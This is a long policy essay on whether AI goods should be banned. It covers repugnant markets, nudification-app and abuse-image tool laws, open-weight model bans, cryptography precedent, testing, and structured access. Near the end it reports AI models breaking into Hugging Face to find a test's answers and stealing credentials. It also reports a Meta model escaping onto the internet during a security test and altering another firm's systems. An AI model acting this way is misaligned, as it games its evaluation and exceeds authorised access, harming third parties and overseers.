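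The book also distinguishes two kinds of opposition. A principled opponent thinks something is wrong regardless of its consequences, and that if a ban fails, the fault lies with the ban. A consequentialist opponent wants a ban because it would prevent harm. Roth complains that public debate shifts between the two without anyone noticing. People who argue about heroin may disagree about whether taking it is wrong, how many people would become addicted under different laws, or how many addicts society is willing to let die rather than treat. Statistics on addiction can help resolve only some of these disagreements.

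People who argue about AI goods can talk past each other in the same way. Someone who objects to the sale of genetic records may think that nobody should profit from another person's body, or may fear that insurers will use the records to refuse cover. A law that kept the records from insurers would largely address the fear but not the objection to profit.

Roth's clearest case of repugnance on its own is dwarf tossing, in which bar customers pay to throw a small person. Some French towns banned it in the 1990s. A man who earned his living by being thrown challenged the ban in court and then at the United Nations, arguing that there was no other work for him in France and that dignity consists in having a job. France's highest administrative court ruled against him, holding that the practice affronted human dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee also accepted the ban as necessary to protect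 public order, which it thought included dignity. In Roth's reading, the committee treated dignity as something that everyone shares and that the sport damaged.

Treating other people's sense of dignity as something a trade can damage turns a moral objection into an externality. It also lets a majority call any trade it dislikes harmful. Anyone making a moral case for prohibition therefore needs to explain what is wrong with the exchange, other than that people object to it.

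### What could make a sale wrong

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz offers four tests for judging a market. The first is vulnerability, or whether somebody is so desperate that they would accept almost any terms. The second is weak agency, where people know too little about what they are agreeing to, or somebody else decides for them, as parents do when they send a child out to work. The other two are whether the market does extreme harm to individuals, including people who took no part in it, and whether it does extreme harm to society, particularly by undermining people's ability to deal with each other as equals.

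A market that does badly on even one test may be what Satz calls noxious, but that is not automatically a reason to ban it. If people sell kidneys because they are destitute, a ban removes the option they preferred and leaves them destitute, so it may be better to reduce their poverty.

Satz's tests could in principle allow a market in anything, provided that the parties were secure and well informed and nobody suffered badly. Michael Sandel disagrees. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he accepts that unfair conditions can make a sale objectionable, but adds a separate objection, which he calls corruption. He argues that putting a price on certain goods degrades them, even if buyer and seller are equally rich. Money cannot buy a friend, because payment destroys the friendship. A purchased kidney still works, but Sandel thinks buying one encourages people to see the body as a collection of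 spare parts.

Elizabeth Anderson had given a fuller account of this idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways. They use a hammer, respect a stranger, love a child and admire a painting. Market rules suit things that people merely use. Under those rules, a buyer owes the seller only the price and can do as they like with the purchase. When the law applies them to something that deserves respect or love, it allows people to treat that thing as less than it is. Anderson made this argument about commercial surrogacy, which she thought treated pregnancy as factory work and the child as a product.

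Roth found similar worries in the long debate over paying kidney donors. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation as heroic generosity but condemned any trade in organs because, he said, it uses the body as an object. By contrast, Roth describes an emerging consensus among Jewish authorities that a donor may accept payment in some circumstances, because saving a life matters so much.

Other opponents worry that allowing a trade can harm people who refuse to take part. If people could sell kidneys, lenders might accept them as collateral, and welfare offices might question applicants who had not sold one. The economist Kaushik Basu argued similarly that once contracts permitting sexual harassment are legal, workers who refuse to sign them are worse off than before. Likewise, if most customers sold their genetic data to an insurer for a discount, the few who refused would pay more to keep theirs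 private, and their refusal might look suspicious.

### Whether money makes the difference

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. In their view, when a sale is wrong, either the act would also be wrong without payment, or the particular deal has a flaw, such as fraud, that better rules can correct. They reject Sandel's worry about what a price expresses, arguing that the meaning of money is a convention that varies between societies, and that a society whose convention leads to deaths has a good reason to change it.

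They do accept that nobody should sell something that nobody should have. Buying child pornography is wrong because possessing it is wrong, and giving it away is no better than selling it. This exception hardly matters for kidneys, which everyone is allowed to have, but it matters a great deal for AI goods, because several of the trades people most want to ban involve things they would object to even as gifts.

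The table applies Satz's tests, and Brennan and Jaworski's question about gifts, to four goods. These books do not cover such goods, so the answers are open to argument.

| | Nudification app | Weights able to help design a pathogen | One person's genome | Ordinary hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a party to the deal desperate? | Rarely | No | Yes, if the seller is poor | Rarely |
| Does someone lack information or a say? | Yes, the person pictured has no say | The parties know enough, but the people at risk have no say | Yes, the seller cannot foresee later uses, and relatives have no say | Sometimes |
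| Extreme harm to individuals? | Yes, in bad cases | Yes, after misuse | Seldom | Seldom |
| Extreme harm to society? | Arguably, to women's standing as equals | Yes, after misuse | Not from one genome | No |
| Would a gift be as bad as a sale? | Yes | Yes, or worse | Usually not | Neither is objectionable |

A nudification app's picture of the colleague would wrong her just as much if the app were free, and more people would use it, so the objection is not about money. Anderson's account explains the wrong fairly well, since the user treats another person as something to use, but he does that by making the picture, whether or not he pays for it. A ban on charging would therefore not address the wrong itself, though it might have some effect, because fewer companies would run and advertise such apps if they could not make money from them. Roth notes that laws sometimes target sales only because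 sales are easier to stop. For example, the Californians who banned horsemeat in restaurants did not approve of eating it at home either.

The moral argument adds little to the argument from danger for weights that could help someone design a pathogen. Such weights fail Satz's tests because of the harm their misuse could cause, and it is hard to see what objection would remain without that risk. They also do not fit Brennan and Jaworski's exception exactly. It would be wrong for most people to possess such a model, but probably not for everyone, since a laboratory that develops vaccines might have a good reason to hold one.

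The genome is the only one of the four goods for which payment itself accounts for much of the moral objection. Someone who gives their genome to a university's cancer study will probably get a letter of thanks. If a company offers $200 for the same file, the people most likely to accept are those who need $200, and they cannot know what the company or its successors will do with the file in twenty years. American law has made a similar distinction for human eggs. When Roth wrote in 2007, women in Massachusetts and California could sell their eggs for fertility treatment but could only donate them for research.

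Brennan and Jaworski would answer that these are faults in the deal. The law could require a plain explanation of the likely uses, a waiting period and a right to withdraw. That seems a good answer to the worry about information, but it does not help the seller's siblings, who share part of the seller's genome and agreed to nothing. However, their complaint is not about payment and applies equally to the cancer study.

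A higher price might not solve the problem of need either. America's National Bioethics Advisory Commission suggested in 2001 that ethics boards worried about poor volunteers in medical experiments might require researchers to pay them less, so that the money would not be too tempting. Lower pay would reduce the temptation but leave the volunteers poorer. It is also hard to find a price that satisfies both this concern and the complaint that low pay is exploitation, which suggests that people who make both complaints object to the sale itself.

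Ordinary hosted access barely raises these problems. A company that pays a monthly fee to have its letters translated doesn't degrade anything. Sandel might object to selling lonely people a chatbot as a friend, but that objection would apply to the particular product and wouldn't justify banning the sale of model access in general.

### Laws against nudification apps and abuse-image generators

Legislators have acted on moral grounds mainly against tools that make sexual images. The European Union banned nudification apps by adding three provisions to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists the Act's outright prohibitions. The provisions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They came from an amending law whose main purpose was to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. That law came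 into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

The ban covers sexual or intimate images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the terms negotiators agreed in May. A company may not place an AI system on the EU market if the system is intended to make such images or lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. A further rule applies to deployers, the Act's word for those who use a system.

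The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". This makes the Article 5 ban much closer to a ban on transfer than a ban on sale. It covers a firm that gives away a nudification app to attract people to its advertisements, but it may not cover a hobbyist who posts a model with no commercial purpose, at least under this phrase. The Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from its other duties, but not from Article 5. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

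Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the law through Parliament, defended the ban in moral terms. He said the apps affect real people, overwhelmingly women, "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". His argument fits the rule against systems built to make such pictures. The rule about safety measures is more like product safety law, because it can cover a general image generator whose developer never wanted anyone to make them. That rule will probably be hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safety measures.

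The UK has gone further for child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating them. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover an app, a file of model weights and hosted access. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Other sections create matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

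This ban covers making and possessing the tools, whether or not anyone pays for them. A person who received one without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, as does someone who had no cause to suspect what it was. Even a ban based on the view that nobody should have these tools makes exceptions for a few people who need them to protect children. Police investigators, the intelligence services and the communications regulator can rely on defences for their work, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved testers hold the tools too.

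The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do. It covers a general image model that somebody has retrained to produce such pictures, but does not obviously cover one that could produce them only if a user tried hard enough. This leaves ordinary developers alone, but it means arguing in court about what a particular file was for.

The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the updated official text still marked section 72 as prospective. The Act received royal assent on 29 April, but section 255 lets ministers choose the day section 72 takes effect.

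A separate part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers nudification tools for pictures of adults. The government's summary of the Act lists the crimes as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply these tools, and does not include possession. This part may already be in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for the police, discusses the tools among the changes that began on 29 June, but also lists some reforms on intimate images as still to come.

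It is unclear how far such laws rest on moral wrong, since real victims are easy to find. Women suffer badly when colleagues or classmates share fake pictures of them, and an economist could justify a ban by that externality alone. Abuse images made entirely by a computer are harder to explain this way. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the law once assumed that every such picture recorded the abuse of a real child. Britain dropped that assumption in 1994, when Parliament extended the offence to realistic fakes, and lawmakers now also justify the bans by public safety and the behaviour of offenders. Evidence could in theory defeat these arguments about consequences, but hardly any supporter of the ban would then change their mind, which suggests that their real objection is one of principle.

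### What the public objects to

Two large surveys, neither about AI, were designed to separate people's moral feelings from their views on what the law should forbid. They show that these feelings and views can be only loosely connected.

Roth and Wang (2020) surveyed about 2,200 people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States for *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*. Everyone read three stories about a poor Filipina called Maria and people from a richer country. In the first, Maria carries a baby for a couple because the wife, a model, does not want to be pregnant. In the second, she sells sex to a visiting businessman. In the third, she and her husband swap kidneys with a foreign couple so that each patient gets a compatible one, and the foreign couple's insurer pays for the surgery. Respondents said whether each arrangement was ethical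 and whether it should be legal.

Majorities in all four countries wanted surrogacy and the kidney swap to be legal, and at least three-quarters of people in each country supported the swap. Only Germany had a clear majority for legal prostitution. Opinion was split in Spain, and most Filipinos and Americans were opposed. The law often differed from majority opinion. Germany and Spain ban surrogacy, and their rules obstruct this kind of kidney swap, though most of their citizens would allow both.

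The bans did not seem to reflect the views of an especially passionate minority either. Among Americans with a view on the kidney swap, 83% of supporters felt strongly about it, compared with 61% of opponents. On prostitution, opponents were more likely than supporters to feel strongly, at 87% compared with 74%. Roth and Wang suspect that organised groups with professional or religious interests explain some of the bans the public does not want.

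On a scale from 0 to 100 for how ethical the surrogacy arrangement was, Germans gave it an average of 45 and Spaniards gave it 46. Both averages are below the midpoint, yet majorities in both countries wanted the arrangement to be legal. Evidently quite a few people find a sale morally dubious but don't want to ban it. A poll that asked only whether selling genomes is wrong would therefore be a poor guide to whether people want a law against it.

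The survey had some weaknesses. Everyone read the stories in the same order, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones, and half of the Filipino sample was under 25. People were also 11 to 19 percentage points more likely to want an arrangement to be legal if it already was in their country. Laws may partly follow opinion, but people may also come to accept whatever their own law allows.

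Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, tested whether the benefit of extra transplants can overcome repugnance at paying kidney donors. They asked 2,666 Americans to compare the existing ban on payment with one of eight alternatives, chosen at random. Under these alternatives, the donor would receive $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in a form such as tax credits, from a public agency or from the patient. Each person said whether they would support the change at each of five levels of extra transplants.

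On average, 57% supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70% did if it produced enough for every patient. Most people held the same view however many transplants payment would produce. About 46% always supported it, and 21% always opposed it, even when it would end the shortage. Only about 18% switched from opposing payment to supporting it as the number of transplants rose.

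The 21% look a lot like Roth's principled opponents, and they were willing to give up money for their view. Respondents chose whether the researchers would donate to a foundation that wants to expand payments to donors, and they could gain or lose money by choosing the donation. In this group, 21.4% chose it, compared with 42.9% of everyone else.

Support did not depend on the amount or form of the payment, but it was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, mainly because respondents thought it unfair that rich patients could use their money to get a kidney. So a good part of the opposition came from concern about who would get the kidneys rather than disgust at putting a price on the body. People who say nobody should sell genetic data might likewise object much less if a public research body bought it and shared the results, but a similar survey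 about AI would be needed to find out.

### Whether repugnance is evidence of wrong

Roth treats repugnance mainly as a constraint on market designers, much like a limit on technology. Californians' objection to eating horses would be an obstacle for a horse meat restaurant in Los Angeles whether or not the objection is justified. A government that wants to permit or ban an AI good likewise has to take public feeling into account because, as Roth and Wang point out, both markets and bans need social support to work well.

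It is much less clear that disgust at a trade tells anyone what is right. What disgusts people has changed too often: Christians once condemned lending at interest, and early life insurance struck people as a wager on death. The feeling is also inconsistent. Many places that forbid dwarf tossing would see nothing wrong with wife carrying, a sport in which men race over obstacles with women on their backs, and which has a world championship in Finland. Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues, whom Roth quotes, argued in 1998 that the usual arguments against selling kidneys are so weak that they must be attempts to justify a feeling people already have. They thought the disgust of the rich and healthy could not justify taking away the only hope of the destitute and dying.

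But people have sometimes been right to find a trade repugnant while the law still allowed it, as with slavery. Roth himself challenges readers who think they are immune to repugnance by pointing out that most arguments for letting a well-informed adult sell a kidney would also let that adult sell an eye, an arm or, for a high enough price, their heart. Few people who are sure that kidney sales should be allowed will be equally sure about heart sales. Avent, in *What is repugnance and why does it matter?*, argues more broadly that economists should find ways to assess what moral beliefs do for a society instead of just noting that people hold them.

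There is also some evidence that repugnance responds to things that matter morally. Hild and Schmidhäuser found signs that people object less to a repugnant market when the parties are closer in wealth, as Satz's test of vulnerability would roughly predict. Together with the finding about who pays for kidneys, this suggests that repugnance is often a rough response to unfairness. It makes sense to treat repugnance as a reason to look for a wrong, and to give it much less weight if nobody can find one.

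A nudification app wrongs the woman in the photograph because she did not agree to the picture it makes. Her complaint would be just as good in a society where nobody else minded. Because the objection is primarily hers and only secondarily that of onlookers, the ban does not rest purely on repugnance and has a much firmer basis than the ban on horsemeat. When someone sells their genome, the concerns are that the seller may be in need or may not understand the sale, and that relatives had no say. Rules on consent and use could reduce most of these problems without a ban.

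Legislators should be particularly cautious about relying on people's feelings about new technology. In the 1970s James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, warned Congress that "all hell will break loose" if in vitro fertilisation went ahead. By the time Robert Edwards won a Nobel prize in 2010 for developing it, millions of people owed their lives to assisted reproduction, though a Vatican spokesman still objected to the award. Thought Economics presents this as Roth's template for how people will argue about gene editing and AI. If so, a ban on an AI good that rests mainly on current feelings should include a date on which legislators must review it.

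## The case against prohibition

People who oppose prohibition mostly have the weights of general-purpose models in mind; hardly anyone defends a free market in nudification apps. Many opponents set out their case in the summer of 2026. That July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that the American government might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A White House official dismissed this as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, but the reports prompted a wave of letters and essays against bans.

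These writers feared a ban that would cover harmless Chinese models and leave dangerous American ones alone. The argument from danger supports a different ban. Some of their arguments therefore defeat a ban based on where a model was made, but are much weaker against a ban on publishing weights that could help someone build a virus.

### Conduct instead of code

Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever program the intruder uses, and most people who run the same program do nothing wrong. JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, concludes in an essay for the Atlantic Council think tank that regulators should "focus on conduct, not code".

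Schnapper-Casteras adds that a ban on Chinese models would have no clear boundary. If a Chinese company publishes a model, an American start-up retrains it to process medical bills, and a French firm hosts the result, it is hard to say whether that model is still Chinese. It is also unclear what the ban would achieve if an American company runs the original on its own servers. He would instead have the government enforce narrower rules. It could prosecute people who use fake accounts to distil a hosted model, refuse to buy products it distrusts, and keep advanced chips from prohibited companies.

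Punishing conduct works badly when the harm is enormous or the culprit is out of reach, which is why Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions on a few capabilities. Schnapper-Casteras's principle of regulating conduct is a sensible default for ordinary software, but he makes an exception to it himself. One of his remedies is for governments to keep chips from a company because of what it might build, which restricts a good before anyone has misused it. People who want to restrict weights give much the same reason.

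The argument does succeed against the ban discussed in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more than most about dangerous weights, but he also rejected that ban in a company statement published on 27 July. He pointed out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use a model would do nothing to stop an attack.

### Competition and cost

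On 22 July, Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against cutting off access to foreign models. They called this a "tax on intelligence" that would raise their costs while competitors abroad could still use any model. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that everyone else would have to pay Anthropic.

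Two days later 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, made a broader case in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let a business use a good model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Many firms can host the same model, so they have to compete on price. A customer that holds the weights can also change supplier without losing its improvements to the model. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

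Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so free models bring them customers. They could still be right, but their stake is a reason to look for figures, and the letters contain few. The founder survey, as the Atlantic Council essay reports it, shows how many respondents used open weights, but not how many used Chinese ones or what switching would cost them.

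Suppose 100 start-ups each spend $20,000 a month running an open-weight model, and a ban leaves them only a hosted model that costs $60,000 a month. Seventy pay the higher price, and the other thirty, which each made a profit of $15,000 a month, close. The seventy together pay an extra $2.8 million a month, all of which becomes profit for the hosted model's owner if that model costs no more to run. Society loses the $450,000 a month that the thirty used to earn, and whatever their customers gained from them. The ban can therefore fairly be called a tax, except that the money goes to rival companies instead of the Treasury. Calabresi and Melamed warned about bans like this, which make some group richer whatever their official reason.

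OpenAI's head of strategic futures made the opposite economic argument, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because free copies discourage investment in better models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and proprietary models. Even if open-weight models do slow investment, someone who fears what the next models will be able to do might count that as an advantage.

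The argument from competition is close to decisive for models that pose no serious danger, since banning them would reduce competition and prevent almost no harm. For dangerous models, the loss of competition is only one of several considerations. The signatories say that businesses should save the most capable models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller ones everywhere else. If most businesses can do that, a ban limited to a handful of the most dangerous weights would cost them fairly little.

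### Safety through openness

Nvidia and the other signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release, but they still think openness may make AI safer. Outside researchers can study an open model and find faults that they might miss in a closed one. And if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need equally capable models.

They got a good example that same month, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the security team first tried to analyse with leading hosted models. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers'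 filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. The attacker was a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their ability to hack, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

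So an open-weight model helped to investigate an attack by models that their developer had kept closed. But the defenders needed a capable, unfiltered model on their own machines in time to be useful, and a developer could provide that by licensing weights to security teams it had already vetted. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, makes a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, where she says the trouble is that no leading provider offers investigators a verified way past the filters. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode is better evidence against a total transfer ban, or against relying on hosted access alone, than against restricting public release.

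The wider comparison with open-source software has a weakness. When volunteers find a flaw in a web server, its owners install the repair because the flaw endangers them. If researchers find that a model will help someone make a poison, the developer can publish a safer version, but a poisoner has good reason to keep the old one because the flaw endangers other people.

Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he worries most about biology, where he expects defence to take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid vaccines in record time. He wants tests to settle the question before each release. If he is right about biology, the argument from openness is fairly good for software but poor for viruses.

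### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most frequently cited case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He sued after the State Department told him that both were munitions and that he needed a licence to export them.

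In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code keeps its protection even though a computer can also run it. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts allow such rules only if they set a short, fixed time limit, provide quick review by a judge, and require the censor to go to court and prove its case. The export rules set a 90-day limit, but the limit stopped applying once officials referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

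Bernstein's victory has no legal force. In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and they never ruled on it. Two other appeals courts later agreed that source code is speech, but one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect the distribution of weights. Programmers write source code partly for each other, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and they mainly serve to tell a machine what to do. Rozenshtein also argues that weights do not gain protection by conveying how the model works, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is also an excellent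 way to teach bank robbery.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the Constitution probably does protect the algorithms that people write to train models. They say the government could require a licence to release weights if it followed proper procedures, but would find it very hard to justify making AI research secret.

*The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman 2020) argues that the First Amendment protects the design files for 3D-printed guns even though criminals could use them. Blackman cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. If data files are speech, the argument may protect training data better than weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the government in published comments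 that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any measures on open models (CDT 2024).

Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about weights, although no court has settled it. His argument also fits Henderson and Lemley's point about copyright, since the fact that no person wrote the weights weakens both a developer's claim to own them and its claim to be speaking through them. But Rozenshtein allows that people may have a right to *use* a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its machine code. He thinks a ban on distributing weights leaves most users unharmed because they can use hosted models instead. That defence would not be available for a law that also prohibited hosted access.

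The dispute over official discretion is more immediate. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, in a secret letter, to keep all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, accepted that real risks might justify limited regulation but objected that the government had imposed the controls without clear and fair standards. Fletcher made a similar complaint about the encryption rules. A legislature could give a ban on release a better chance of surviving in court by including the time limits and judicial review that the encryption rules lacked.

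### Power in the hands of those who keep the model

If the law stops everyone else from holding a powerful model, its developer still has it, and perhaps the developer's government does too. Nvidia and the other signatories warn that this leaves critical technology with a few providers. The June order, a letter from one department, cut off every customer in the world from two models, and R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that they were unavailable for 18 days. A company running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. Nobody can recall published weights, which worries supporters of prohibition but also protects users from a supplier or government that wants to cut them off.

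Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. But Fortune (2026) reported that he told critics open models only partly solve this, because they need that computing power too. A small firm that downloads a very large model will probably have to rent machines from one of the same big companies.

Even partial relief is worth something, because if several firms host the same model, a customer turned away by one can go to another. A terrorist can do the same, so for dangerous weights the benefit and the harm both come from the freedom to switch hosts. Still, the argument raises a problem that supporters of a ban often neglect. Banning transfer does not reduce what the holder can do with a model, so someone has to check the holder.

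### The precedent of cryptography

Opponents of bans often compare model weights with encryption, which the United States tried to control for decades. After the Second World War, the government classed all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and getting one could take months. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

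No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened encryption there as well. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building two versions of a product was expensive, so companies sold the weak version to Americans too.

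The strength of an encryption system depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer of the time could crack in about a month. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as many possibilities, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. But equipment soon became much faster, and at the end of the decade the technology journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

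The government gave way in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out:

| Year | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way to recover users' keys within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, after one review, except to embargoed or terrorist countries |
| 1999–2000 | Keys of any length to most private buyers, after a technical review, except in seven countries |

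The government faced several pressures to loosen the controls. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption. Chalmers wrote that the controls had been a bonanza for suppliers in Australia, Ireland and Israel. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress, where members introduced bills to loosen the rules. The Bernstein ruling came four months before the government announced its largest concession, although nobody can say how much it contributed.

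People also got around the controls. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called PGP with keys far longer than the rules allowed. MIT Press then published its source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge the publication.

Model weights resemble encryption in some important ways. Diffie and Landau note that the encryption protecting a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from the encryption protecting a top-secret message. Similarly, a model that helps design vaccines may also help design weapons. Both goods cost almost nothing to copy, foreign suppliers offer both, and a ban on either hurts honest users at home the most.

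But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Its spread hindered spies and the police, whereas the worst misuse of a model could kill large numbers of people. One programmer could write PGP, but training a leading model takes huge data centres, so a government has far fewer developers to watch. A bank that could not buy strong encryption had to use weak encryption, while a company that cannot download a model can often rent it.

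Diffie and Landau, who disliked the export controls on encryption, call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography both abroad and at home, though people tell the story as if the controls had simply failed. The precedent is therefore poor evidence that nobody can restrict a good that is easy to copy, but it does support the claim that a restriction can work for years and mostly hurt the wrong people. Even after the government relaxed the controls, exporters of strong encryption still needed a technical review and could not sell to certain countries.

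### Testing before release

In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open model weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting some weights later.

The NTIA's plan for timing restrictions is sensible, but it depends on the government acting before open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. Open-weight models tend to gain abilities some time after hosted models do, so officials could test the best hosted models and use the interval, which the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", to decide what to do. A restriction would work best before the ability appeared in any open model. However, the NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor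 many of the risks, and the interval can be short. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on coding tests, and it did so within weeks of Fable's release, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

In his July statement, Amodei proposes a way to act before there is evidence of harm. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but he wants the law to require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it shows signs that it might misbehave. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic sells hosted access and might gain if open releases became harder, but it would also have gained from the ban on Chinese models that Amodei opposes.

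Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a similar case from outside the industry. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but objects that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the new model from the tests its predecessor would face.

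Critics reply that such tests are pointless, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, by distilling or retraining them. This is true, but a provider can at least close the account of a customer who tries. A better answer would be to test what open models can do with their safeguards removed. An open model would then face a harder test than a hosted model with the same abilities, because filters could help the hosted model pass.

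MacCarthy accepts that reviews mean little unless the law forbids models that fail them. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, but a compulsory test with no consequences would achieve little. Their position therefore includes a prohibition on models that fail. Nvidia and the other signatories instead want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable standard for a hosted service, which its provider can correct after something goes wrong, but published weights cannot be withdrawn after they have caused harm.

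## The case for licensed and rationed access

Some people want to treat dangerous AI models like morphine, which hospitals can buy but shops cannot legally sell to just anyone. They accept that models able to break into networks or design viruses should not be on open sale, but they see no reason to keep them from a hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory. They then have to explain who should get access and who should decide.

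### How structured access works

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Hosted access lets people use the model without giving them the file.

Publishing only part of the software doesn't ration access. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The program was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

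Suppose a hospital's security team wants a model that will write working attacks to test the hospital's own network. Under structured access, the provider first checks who the applicants are and what they want the model for, then permits certain kinds of work. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and left the rest for OpenAI to judge case by case. The provider can also cap the number of questions a customer asks, which slows distillation.

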